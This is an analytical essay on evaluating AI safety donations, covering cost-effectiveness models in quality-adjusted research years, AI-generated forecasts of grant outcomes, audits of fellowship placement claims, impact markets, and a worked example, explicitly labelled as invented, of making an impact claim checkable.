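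Coefficient Giving's continued support for MATS is some evidence that its investigations were favourable. But outsiders can't tell whether it compared fellows with rejected applicants or relied on the alumni surveys that MATS has published. One commenter wanted Coefficient Giving to start by publishing its estimates for grants of more than $10 million.

Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* why AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, which publishes detailed evaluations of charities, mostly in global health. Michael Dickens replied that an evaluator would have to invent highly uncertain inputs, and that changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy pointed out that GiveWell relied on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field had existed, while a line of AI research could go out of fashion within a few years. She also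 thought that too few small and medium-sized donors would use the results. Neel Nanda, a researcher, suggested estimates that hold only for people who share a stated set of assumptions.

Chen blamed incentives as well. The large funders can raise money without publishing their analyses, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Independent reviewers need a thick skin to criticise people in such a close-knit field. Chen said in September 2025 that Manifund would probably publish rudimentary evaluations soon. By April 2026 it had published one evaluation, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and planned no others.

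*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* shows how little an outsider can do alone. After about 20 hours of work, its author had found six nonprofits seeking donations to make superintelligent systems safe, but was unsure how to rank them. The author wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus and not the other nonprofits, though the others might never have applied. One proposal was to let experts comment anonymously, with ready-made responses such as "Right idea, wrong team".

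The objections apply most strongly to a public ranking of where to give next. They apply less to a review of old grants, because the state of the field in 2019 will not change, and a reviewer can still ask what a grantee produced and who else might have funded it. Privacy is a serious objection to publishing verdicts on individuals, but Sempere's table of totals shows that a reviewer can publish results without individual verdicts. A commenter suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund spend 2 per cent of its grant money on outside evaluation. At its rate of spending in 2022 and early 2023, that would have been about $180,000 a year, probably enough to employ a full-time evaluator.

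## Cost-effectiveness models and forecasts

A review of past grants can show a donor which projects did well, but she has to decide on her next grant before it has produced any results. For a numerical estimate in advance, she can use a cost-effectiveness model, which multiplies a series of assumptions to estimate impact per dollar, or a forecast, which estimates the chance of an outcome with and without her money. Both require somebody to guess what would happen without the organisation, but they make the guess explicit, so other people can dispute it.

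### Research years as a unit

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released models it had commissioned to help it choose among fieldbuilding programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* has a companion analysis of programmes for professionals, and both measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research, or 2,000 hours, by a scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works in the present, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

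The modellers convert all other research into this unit with weights. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts as a tenth of an hour. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off in a model, gets a relevance of 10 because the Center considers it ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Over a career, a participant produces

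**QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt**

Here *s* combines the participant's chances of getting each kind of research job with the weight for that job, and *a* is ability. Inside the integral, *h* is time spent on research, *r* is the topic's relevance, *p* is productivity relative to its peak, *d* is the discount for later work, and *k* is the chance of still being in the AI profession. The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, sum the differences across participants, and divide by the cost in millions of dollars.

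The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, so each produces an expected 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. This whole benefit comes from the assumption that, without the programme, the students would have the same careers but work on irrelevant topics, which count for nothing.

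The estimates for actual programmes use all the inputs. The last two rows are baselines, in which a donor pays a talented researcher to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
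| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last column is an average at one budget, and a donor can't expect more money to do equally well. For example, spending $1 million on conference parties would not produce 29,000 research years. The modellers also considered a version of the workshop with $75,000 less in awards, which costs $35,000 and still produces 250 QARYs. The extra $75,000 therefore buys only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the full workshop's average.

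The figures are also unfair to some organisations. The Atlas Fellowship had broader aims than technical research, and its organisers were too busy to check the inputs, although the modellers say they leaned towards optimism when unsure. An organisation that works only with politicians would score zero, because QARYs don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

### Discounting later research

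The modellers count research done a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research done today. At that rate, research done in eight years, about when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate, is worth 17 per cent (0.8⁸) as much as the same research done today. Someone who thinks safety research will become 20 per cent more valuable each year, because the most useful work needs more advanced AI models to study, would value it at 430 per cent, about 26 times the modellers' figure.

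The argument for the 20 per cent rate is that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so an early researcher has more influence than a late one. The modellers guess that if the study of AI models' inner workings had begun a year earlier, the field would now have 20 per cent more researchers. That is plausible if researchers attract other researchers. If a topic grows mainly because AI has become more capable or funders have more money, starting it a year earlier would add fewer researchers, and the argument would support a lower rate. Expecting powerful AI to arrive soon is a separate reason for a high rate.

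Discounting, lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI together cut the estimates by a factor of about 14 for the professional programmes, 20 for the student group, 50 for MLSS and the stipends, and 70 for the Atlas Fellowship, which has the youngest participants. The order of the student programmes mostly stays the same at other discount rates. The exception is the student group, which includes doctoral students already doing research. It ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

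### Which assumptions matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the estimate changes. For the student programmes, the modellers varied fixed costs by a factor of about three, the gap between scientists and other researchers by the same factor, and students' job prospects by a third. Only one of these changes moved any estimate by a factor of three or more. This result offers limited reassurance, because a third is a small change for job prospects. The rate at which AI Safety Camp creates new researchers, for example, is uncertain by a factor of about six.

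Relevance matters far more. The modellers calculate that a programme's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics are relevant. A 10 per cent chance that a student moves from an irrelevant topic to one rated 100 is worth the same as a 1 per cent chance of a move to one rated 1,000. People who work on AI safety disagree about ratings by at least a factor of ten.

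The modellers' hypothetical prize for research on "power aversion", a topic they rate at 100, shows the effect. It would cost $15,000 less than the Trojan Detection Challenge but produce 490 QARYs instead of 26. Part of the difference arises because the modellers assume that half the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered the trojans contest were already working on trojans, so the contest changed less of what they did. The rest comes from the rating of 100, which is the Center's opinion. The Center also rated topics for its own programmes, including MLSS.

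### Criticisms of the inputs

The estimate for the NeurIPS social surprised readers most. The event cost about $15 per attendee, and the model implies that it produced roughly half a QARY for each one. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. One commenter, who wasn't sure they had read the code correctly, calculated that the event must have raised the average relevance of attendees' research by 25 per cent, and asked where that number came from.

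The modellers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had weighted the answers by the Center's relevance ratings. They accepted that this was far from perfect and hoped to survey participants in future. They also argued that the ranking of the professional programmes didn't depend much on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differed by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The critic objected that the factor of two is itself a guess. If workshops changed a hundred times as many people's research as parties did, the ranking would be different. The companion analysis recommends, in a footnote, the better method of comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

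Other readers asked how one scientist could do 84 years of research in a year. The modellers explained that the scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from an irrelevant topic to one rated 10, which makes 100 QARYs, and that discounting and productivity reduce this to 84. For a doctoral student, they multiply the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, 5 for the number of years, and roughly 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5, or 8.7 with more exact inputs. They defended the 0.1 weight by saying that an average scientist probably has more than ten times the citations of an average doctoral student.

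Those replies explain the arithmetic but not why the scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability. Elsewhere the modellers write that researchers' abilities may turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody can be nearly so confident about this in advance. A donor has to choose a scientist in advance, and if that scientist turns out to have average ability, the baseline falls from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million. MLSS, which had looked nine times worse than hiring a scientist, then does slightly better. Another commenter asked about the source of the student participants' ability scores, which range from 0.9 for MLSS to 1.5 for doctoral students in the university group. Those differences are too small to affect the ranking much.

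The formula omits replaceability. If a participant takes a research job that someone else would have done almost as well, the model still counts all of the participant's work. This inflates the figures for the student programmes, which depend on careers, more than those for the professional programmes, whose participants mostly have research posts already.

### AI Safety Camp in research years

Holton, who wrote Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, tried to convert its results into QARYs after a commenter pointed him to the Center's models. He used a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, from the middle of his estimates, and assumed that each would do ten years of quality-adjusted research, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million.

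Holton thought this was close to the Center's estimate for MLSS, but the final estimate for MLSS is 19, and the nearest match is the undergraduate stipends at 340. He had also described his ten years as already discounted. A commenter pointed out that this is impossible at a 20 per cent rate, because even an endless career adds up to only 1 / 0.2, or five, discounted years. The commenter also noted that the Center gives engineers a tenth of the weight of scientists. Holton then recalculated, assuming that half of the new researchers became scientists and ignoring the rest.

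| Step | Multiply by | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of research for $30,000 | – | 333 |
| Discount later years by 20% a year | 0.45 | 149 |
| Count only the half who become scientists | 0.5 | about 75 |
| Start three years later | 0.51 | 38 |

Holton gave the figure of 75 and noted that a three-year delay would halve it. Each of the three corrections roughly halves the estimate. Other assumptions have much less effect. Counting the engineers at a tenth instead of zero raises the result by 10 per cent, and assuming a career of twenty years instead of ten raises it by 11 per cent, because the second decade is heavily discounted.

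The cost per researcher has a larger effect. With the lowest figure from Arb's assessment, $6,000, the estimate rises from 38 to 190. With $187,500, which results from the most cautious conversion rate and the larger budget, it falls to 6. Relevance has the largest effect, and Holton implicitly set it at 1 by leaving it out of his calculation. If the Camp's researchers work on topics that the Center rates at 10, the estimate becomes 380. The figure for hiring the baseline scientist is 170, so the Camp goes from looking much worse than that option to looking more than twice as good. A donor using this model should therefore find out what the Camp's alumni work on, and how much of it she thinks is useful, before she worries about the length of their careers.

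Applying this method to research groups is harder. Kniejski asked on Manifund for between $500 and $3,000 for a *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, which would compare groups by their papers, citations and funding. He had found only four earlier cost-effectiveness estimates, including the Center's and Arb's. Kidd offered part of the money but expected the project to be quite hard. Chen doubted that cost-effectiveness was a good measure for research, since other research fields don't usually use it. Kniejski gave up the grant about two months later. He didn't need the money, and after reading about the groups' theories of change he had concluded that nobody knew what to do in technical research. He thought fieldbuilding and governance might be easier to assess.

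### Forecasts that depend on a grant

A forecast can avoid converting everything into one unit by asking about a single event. If *Y* is the event and *g* is the size of a grant, its estimated effect is

**Δ = P(Y if the donor gives g) − P(Y if the donor gives nothing)**

The two probabilities must describe the results of the donor's choice, so a forecaster has to imagine the same project, on the same day, with and without the grant. The success rates of funded and unfunded projects cannot replace these probabilities, because a selection effect would distort the comparison.

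In 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied this method to 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors at the end of July. The author works for FutureSearch, which sells the AI forecasting tool that produced the figures. The tool forecast each proposal's outcomes with no funding, part of the requested amount, and the full amount. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

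The general question was whether a named outsider would, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. Passing citations and attention on social media did not count. FutureSearch wrote a specific version for each organisation. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for example, it asked whether two official proceedings would cite journalism the center had supported. It left out projects that didn't fit the question, including a community space.

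| Organisation | Amount requested | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 points |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | $1m | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47m | 11% | 27% | 16 points |
| PauseAI US, a campaign group | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 points |

A donor who chose the project most likely to succeed would fund the Tarbell Center, where the donation would make the least difference. The Center already has a budget of several million dollars, according to the summarised reasoning in FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*. In the same document, a donation to Timaeus is also forecast to make little difference, because Timaeus had merged into Resolution and the researchers had recently received large institutional funding. The Timaeus proposal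 dated from 2024, which suggests that the list of open proposals included at least one that no longer needed funding.

### Outcomes of unequal value

FutureSearch warns that the size of the difference doesn't show which proposal is best, because the outcomes differ in value and the grants in size. For ControlAI, the outcome is that 250 current members of the European Parliament or of parliaments in G7 countries other than the United States have publicly signed its statements. Forethought, a research group, asked for $2.9 million. Its outcome is that two official policy documents cite new research as a basis for action, and the full amount would raise the chance of this from 12 to 21 per cent. Per dollar, the gift to ControlAI raises the chance of its outcome by ten times as many percentage points. Forethought is therefore the better choice only if its outcome is worth more than ten times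 as much, which the donor has to judge.

Dividing the forecast gains by cost reorders the whole list. AI Safety Camp asked for $50,000, which would raise its chance of success from 16 to 26 per cent. That is 20 percentage points per $100,000, compared with about 3 for ControlAI. But the forecast covers only whether recognised organisations adopt two of the Camp's research outputs. Holton and Yagudin thought the Camp's main product was new researchers, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would miss most of its value.

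A yes-or-no outcome also hides how many signatures a gift adds. FutureSearch puts ControlAI's starting count at 120 to 130 qualifying signatures, so ControlAI needs about four more a month to reach 250. If a gift raised the final total from 180 to 240, the result would count as a failure, but if it raised the total from 249 to 250, the result would count as a success. An estimate of the number of signatures with and without the gift would be more useful to a donor. The tool's reasoning includes an estimate that the first $250,000 would add 25 to 45 signatures.

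The demand for public documentation creates a different problem in the forecast for Transluce, which makes tools for studying what AI systems do. FutureSearch estimates that the full $1.96 million would raise from 21 to 31 per cent the chance that two AI developers or government institutes report using the tools in official evaluations. It believes many organisations already use the tools privately, and that money would help mainly by paying for efforts to make developers disclose more about their evaluations. The 10-point increase is therefore weak evidence of whether the tools make evaluations better.

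### What other donors would do

The forecast for a gift of $0 includes whatever other donors would give, so in principle the difference between forecasts already allows for funding displacement. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher on the list, had $100,000 arranged and was funded through 2026, and the tool's reasoning includes the possibility that a large gift might crowd out later grants to him. For ControlAI, the tool predicts that a large public donation would instead encourage other funders.

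This is the right comparison for a donor, but ControlAI's 31 points combine the effect of what the group would do with the $1 million and the effect of money that other donors would add. If that money would otherwise have gone to another good project, the true gain is smaller. FutureSearch could separate the two effects by forecasting how much each organisation would raise at each level of giving.

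The user can also change the tool's assumptions. The sample code in FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* includes the assumption that no other funder will replace a gift the donor declines to make. This would lower the estimated chance of success without the gift and so increase the gift's apparent effect. A donor comparing two figures therefore needs to know which assumption produced each. The published forecasts also used no information about the donor, although a gift from a well-known foundation might attract more additional funding than the same amount from an unknown donor.

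The forecasts are weakest where grantmakers have private knowledge. The tool ran an average of 78 searches and read about 39 web pages per proposal, but nobody contacted the applicants. FutureSearch itself warns that the tool pays too little attention to red flags that barely change the chance of the outcome.

### Checking the forecasts

None of the 18 forecasts can be checked in full until the end of 2028. FutureSearch claims its tool has beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions. It also compared the tool with a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code, on three of the proposals. With no gift, Claude Code estimated ControlAI's chance at 55 per cent, compared with the tool's 39 per cent, and the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent. Claude Code had relied on ControlAI's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, though, it found favourable evidence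 that the tool had missed, including that the lab's chief executive advises the EU on implementing its AI law.

The gap of 17 points for the GPAI Policy Lab is larger than the 16 points that the tool attributes to a gift of $2.47 million. An error that affects every level of giving equally would cancel out in the difference, so the tool may still be right about the money. But the gap does show that two AI systems given the same question and background can disagree by more than the effect a donor wants to measure. (The tool's maker has other ties to the field. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records a $606,600 grant to the company, and the tool has to predict what that same funder, now Coefficient Giving, will do.)

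Forecasters usually score a prediction with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If ControlAI receives the $1 million and reaches 250 signatures, the forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09, while a forecaster who thought the money would make no difference and stayed at 39 per cent scores 0.37. *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects*, an earlier experiment with human forecasters, also ranked them by accuracy, and Gavin Leech of Arb came first.

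Such scores can test each probability but not the difference between two of them, because the donor can make only one of the choices. A forecaster could be accurate about organisations that received no gift and badly wrong about what a gift would have done. Adding up the results doesn't help much with so few proposals. The forecasts imply about six successes if the donor gives the 18 organisations nothing and eight or nine if she gives them all the full amount, but luck could easily move the total by two.

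A funder could test the differences by choosing at random which proposals to support. In the tool's forecasts, a full gift raises the chance of success by 14 percentage points on average. With nine proposals in each group, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 66 points or more. Detecting a difference of 14 points would take about 190 proposals in each group, and at the average request of $877,000 the grants would cost about $167 million. Only the largest funders could afford that, but with grants of $50,000 the total would be less than $10 million.

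Smaller donors can test forecasts of the steps that come before the outcome. They could use the tool to forecast how much ControlAI will have raised by mid-2027 if they give nothing, and how many new signatures it will have by then. If other donors fill the funding gap much faster than forecast, the tool's estimates of what a gift adds are probably too high. A donor would learn this a year and a half before the original question closes.

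## Criteria for a claim of past impact

An organisation describing its own past already knows the results when it chooses which outcome to report, which people to count and when to count them, whereas a forecaster has to name an outcome in advance. Readers can correct for some of this selection if the claim is detailed enough.

AI safety has no agreed standard for that detail, although Coefficient Giving has said it may start an internal project to set clearer standards for careers programmes. The ten criteria below are based on problems that evaluators repeatedly encounter. The last column shows how many of the 17 talent programmes in Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit met each criterion, where she reported a number.

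| Criterion | What can go wrong without it | Programmes meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | "Works in AI safety" may mean a salaried post or an unpaid blog | – |
| Denominator | Twenty successes could come from 25 people or 500 | – |
| Response rate | Successful alumni are more likely to reply | 2 |
| Stated alternative | Readers assume that nothing would have happened otherwise | – |
| Comparison group | Good selection looks like good training | 0 |
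| Full costs | Leaving out salaries makes a programme look cheap | 1 |
| Outcomes fixed in advance | The organisation can pick whichever measure came out best | 0 |
| Failures reported | Harm and wasted effort disappear from the total | 2 (caveats beside the headline figure) |
| Other contributors named | Several organisations claim the same researcher | – |
| Evaluator without a stake | Doubtful cases all go the organisation's way | 1 (published outside assessment) |

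Meeting one criterion doesn't make up for missing another. Even if every participant answers a survey, for example, they may misjudge how much they learned. The evaluators of an advice service for farmers, writing on the development website NextBillion, compared a satisfaction survey with a randomised trial. More farmers were enthusiastic about the service than critical of it, but the trial found that it had failed in its main aim of improving their knowledge of good farming practice.

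Choosing outcomes in advance reduces the risk of mistaking luck for impact. If a programme has no effect and its staff test ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. An earlier estimate also helps explain a good result. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that New Incentives, a Nigerian cash-transfer programme, proved about twice as cost-effective as staff had originally estimated. Part of the gain came from growth and efficiency, but part came from a fall in the Nigerian currency, which let each donated dollar buy more.

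In a field this small, it may be hard to find an evaluator with no stake in the result. Holton and Yagudin disclosed in Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, but readers can see which judgements to check.

### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters's sample included research fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs, courses such as ARENA and BlueDot Impact, and policy programmes such as Talos and Horizon. She used AI to find the programmes' published claims and extract the figures, then checked every figure by hand against the live page. This catches errors in what the AI found but not reports it missed, so her counts of zero are less certain than her quotations. The zeros are probably still right, because people who run or work with such programmes replied at length and none pointed to a published comparison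 group.

The audit found some of the most impressive figures in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs stated only in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. Talos gave its figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report. Kairos, which runs several programmes, had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people. Some programmes published different placement rates in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to updates rather than dishonesty.

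She also criticised BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, for claiming that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot didn't define such a role, say how many graduates it had counted or explain its method. That criticism is fair, but BlueDot has published better evidence elsewhere. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the course's 342 participants were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by the time of the analysis. The analysis used online records and a survey from January 2024.

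The 123 people are 36 per cent of participants (BlueDot gives 37), and the increase of 105 is 31 per cent. Of those 105, 20 expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. So the course brought at most 6 per cent of its participants into the field this way. The other 85 already hoped to work in the field, and BlueDot claims to have helped them find roles sooner and do better work in them. Readers can follow each step from 36 per cent to 6, but there is no comparison group, and some of the 20 might have found the field another way.

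The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its impact assessment, but ML4Good wasn't one of the 17, so the counts don't change.

Thomas-Walters also thought that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the Camp probably did so because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. He added that MATS had the most money of the 17 programmes and tried to share a lot of data.

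MATS is an exception to the pattern, and one outside assessment among 17 programmes is too few to establish a rule. But Kidd's explanation also implies that programmes publish evidence when they need it to raise money. If so, a large funder could get far more evidence by making publication a condition of its grants.

### Paying for work after its results are known

Most donors treat past impact as evidence of what an organisation will do next. In retroactive funding, the buyer pays for the past result itself, so an error in the claim leads to the wrong price. *Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014) proposed that anyone who does something good should own a certificate for it, which they could sell. Buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, and try to collect certificates for as much good as possible.

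Paying for finished work does good by encouraging people to start new projects in the hope of selling them later, since it can't change what has already been done. Those people need money to live on in the meantime, so later schemes added investors. In an example from Manifund, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a forecasting project, a foundation later values the whole project at $18,000, and he sells his half for $9,000. For legal reasons, he can use his $6,000 profit only for donations to charity.

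Supporters think this would help small organisations in particular. A large fund can't practically investigate hundreds of tiny projects, but an investor who already knows one of the founders can judge that project with little effort. The large fund then only has to look at the projects that worked.

### What buyers paid, and how they decided

Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried the idea without investors in 2015, announcing it in *10k of experimental EA funding*. *Impact purchase first round results* describes eight submissions, and Christiano and Grace bought parts of two. They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn about whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3 per cent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel.

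To compare the projects, they estimated how much each would add to donations within effective altruism. They guessed that a full understanding of donation matching would add $6,000 a year, that Kuhn's post supplied a thirtieth of that understanding, and that the benefit would last three years, which gives $600. They chose the three-year limit partly to allow for the same information becoming available from other sources, so the estimate partly accounts for what would have happened without the post.

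About 1,300 people had gone to the parties, and Christiano and Grace valued each person's attendance at $15. They thought that central organisation had doubled the scale of the event, and gave Habryka half the credit for the increase. That made his share a quarter of the total, or $4,875. (It is also his Shapley value, if the local organisers would have attracted half as many people without him and he would have attracted nobody without them.)

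They declined to value teaching at a summer programme, mentoring, and arranging for other people to translate papers. Christiano had been involved in the summer programme, and it was hard to separate one teacher's contribution from the others'. They also refused to buy from a collaboration unless its members had agreed on their shares. These rules would exclude much of what small AI safety organisations do, since teaching and mentoring are the main work of the training programmes.

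*Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) reports that the first $5,000 of a planned $10,000 had been spent. Careful valuation took too much effort for sums this small, so for the remaining money sellers would need to submit only a price and a one-sentence description.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, ran a larger trial with investors, covering forecasting projects rather than AI safety. Five judges valued 18 projects, and the buyers offered the median valuation for each, according to Alexander's *Impact market mini grants results*. Using the median stops one eccentric judge from setting the price, but it also stops a judge who has understood something the others missed. One judge valued an impact market for Indian investigative journalism at $50,000, but the other four gave much lower figures. The median was $1,000, although the average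 must have been at least $10,000.

Alexander admitted that the judges were confused by that project. It was also unfinished, so they had to predict whether it would succeed, and retroactive funding is supposed to make such predictions unnecessary. He offered the founder and the main investor a choice between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 later, depending on how the project turned out.

The most profitable project was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, which attracted 60 students. Alexander assumed that the course would run for three years and that 5 per cent of its students, or nine people, would become committed members of the community. He took off half for those who would have joined anyway, then assumed that two of the remaining four would each do $100,000 worth of good. That comes to $200,000, but he put the total at $100,000. The judges' median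 was $7,500. Alexander gave a lower value partly because the course had little to do with forecasting and partly because he distrusted his own arithmetic. The investor had paid $300 and made 25 times his money.

Investors spent $33,220 on the 18 projects, and the buyers paid about $31,000, including extra offers for two projects they especially liked. Only three projects made a profit for their investors, and most of the others lost money. Austin Chen of Manifund was an investor, judge and buyer for one of the three profitable projects. Alexander allowed this because it was a trial and Chen was giving away more than he stood to gain, but a larger market would need a stricter rule.

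### Projects that might do harm

An investor can lose only her stake, so she may profit from backing projects that do harm on average. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $150,000 worth of harm. On average it does $25,000 of harm, so a careful grantmaker would refuse it. But an investor who expects to sell it for $100,000 if it goes well, and for nothing if it goes badly, would receive $50,000 on average, a profit of $30,000.

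A buyer can remove this incentive by promising never to pay more than the project seemed worth when it began, including its possible harm. In the example, the buyer would pay nothing even if the project succeeded. The buyer then has to reconstruct what people knew at the start, which brings back much of the difficulty of ordinary grantmaking, and has to count all of a project's effects, not just those its founders advertise. Neither was a pressing issue for a podcast about forecasting, but publishing research on dangerous AI abilities could do serious damage.

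One critic of impact markets argued that the extra projects they fund are those no ordinary funder would support, and that such projects are unusually likely to do harm. Linch's cases of adverse selection support this worry. The argument is weaker for projects that were too small for large funders to look at. Manifund ran another market alongside Alexander's 2024 grants. Alexander's team gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and the remaining applicants could then seek investors. Those investors were therefore choosing among projects that judges had already passed over.

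### Why the markets stayed small

AI Safety Impact Markets applied the idea to AI safety in 2023, and its founders renamed it GiveWiki later that year. It combined donors' records with evaluations of finished projects to recommend where to give next. GiveWiki reported that about 50 donors with a total budget of $614,401 wanted to use the recommendations. This was money they might give, not money they had paid for results. GiveWiki told users who registered their own donations that they would probably influence less than a tenth of that budget.

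The 2024 market had more than 50 proposals, including some on AI alignment. Manifund named five funders that would award prizes a year later, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together the five gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, but investors could not know how much of that would go to finished projects.

By 2026 Manifund had concluded that its small trials "didn't pan out". In *What happened to impact markets?*, it explains that few people have the skills of a good early investor, and that the coordination isn't worthwhile at small scale. It now thinks founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies, in which a funder can buy shares. When its representative proposed a session on impact markets at a conference that year, nobody signed up, although Christiano was one of the speakers.

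A commenter on *What happened to impact markets?* gave two other reasons: most of the work that buyers reward would have happened anyway, and people won't start a project for a prize they may never get. If a project costs $5,000 and its founder expects a one in four chance of finding a buyer, the price has to exceed $20,000 for the money alone to justify starting. Manifund replied that it had never done very large retroactive funding, so the schemes so far are weak evidence of what a reliable buyer with $10 million a year could achieve.

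For now Manifund plans to demonstrate its valuations with pretend money. Such valuations depend on judgements about credit, as in its $7.6 million valuation of its early grant to Timaeus. *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million grant and divides the result by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. The 20 per cent share is a judgement, and if Timaeus deserves less than about 14 per cent, the stake is worth less than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme has spent.

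### Rewriting a claim so that others can check it

Suppose a training programme advertises that "80% of our alumni work in AI safety". That figure would be about average. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found, in preliminary results, that around 80 per cent of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships were still in the field. All the numbers from here on are invented.

The programme admitted 120 people in 2023 and 2024. Sixty answered its survey, and 48 of them said they worked in AI safety. The staff then defined the outcome as a full-time, paid job whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI, held 18 months after the admission decision, and published the definition. Six of the 48 said they were volunteers or part-time students, which leaves 42.

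Next, a consultant with no ties to the programme looks up everyone on a mixed list of admitted and rejected applicants, without knowing who was admitted. The consultant confirms the 42 and finds that 24 of the 60 people who didn't reply also have such jobs, making 66 out of 120. Twenty of the 120 already had one when they applied, and 16 of those still do. Leaving out all 20 gives 50 out of 100. This ignores any help the programme gave those 20, but stops it from taking credit for jobs they already had.

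The comparison group is the 100 most narrowly rejected applicants who had no such job when they applied. Eighteen months later, 38 have one.

| Step | People with safety jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the survey answers | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Apply the definition | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Look up everyone admitted | 66 of 120 | 55% |
| Leave out those who already had such jobs | 50 of 100 | 50% |
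| Subtract the rate among near-miss applicants | 50 of 100 against 38 of 100 | 12 points |

The programme cost $1.2 million, including salaries, stipends and office space. A donor who applied the original 80 per cent to all 120 alumni would count 96 successes at $12,500 each. With 12 additional people in safety jobs, the cost is $100,000 each. That may still be a good use of money, but the cost is eight times what the advertisement implied.

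The staff also ask employers what they would have done without the person they hired, and ask alumni which other programmes they attended. The rewritten claim might then read:

> We admitted 120 people in 2023 and 2024, of whom 100 did not already have a full-time, paid job reducing risks from AI. Eighteen months after our decision, 50 of those 100 had such a job, compared with 38 of the 100 similar applicants we most narrowly rejected. We estimate that 12 got these jobs because of us, but the true number could be from none to 26. The programme cost $1.2 million, or $100,000 for each of the 12. Employers told us that a quarter of the posts our alumni filled would otherwise have stayed empty. Fifteen of the 50 had also attended another programme, as had 14 of the rejected applicants. Nine people left our programme early, and four now work on making AI more capable. We chose our definition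 after surveying our alumni, but published it before anyone looked up the jobs counted here. A consultant with no ties to us looked them up without knowing whom we had admitted.

A programme with 15 alumni is too small to measure a difference of 12 points. Its staff could still define the outcome, look up all 15 people in an afternoon, publish the full cost, and state that they don't know how many of the 15 would have found such jobs without the programme.
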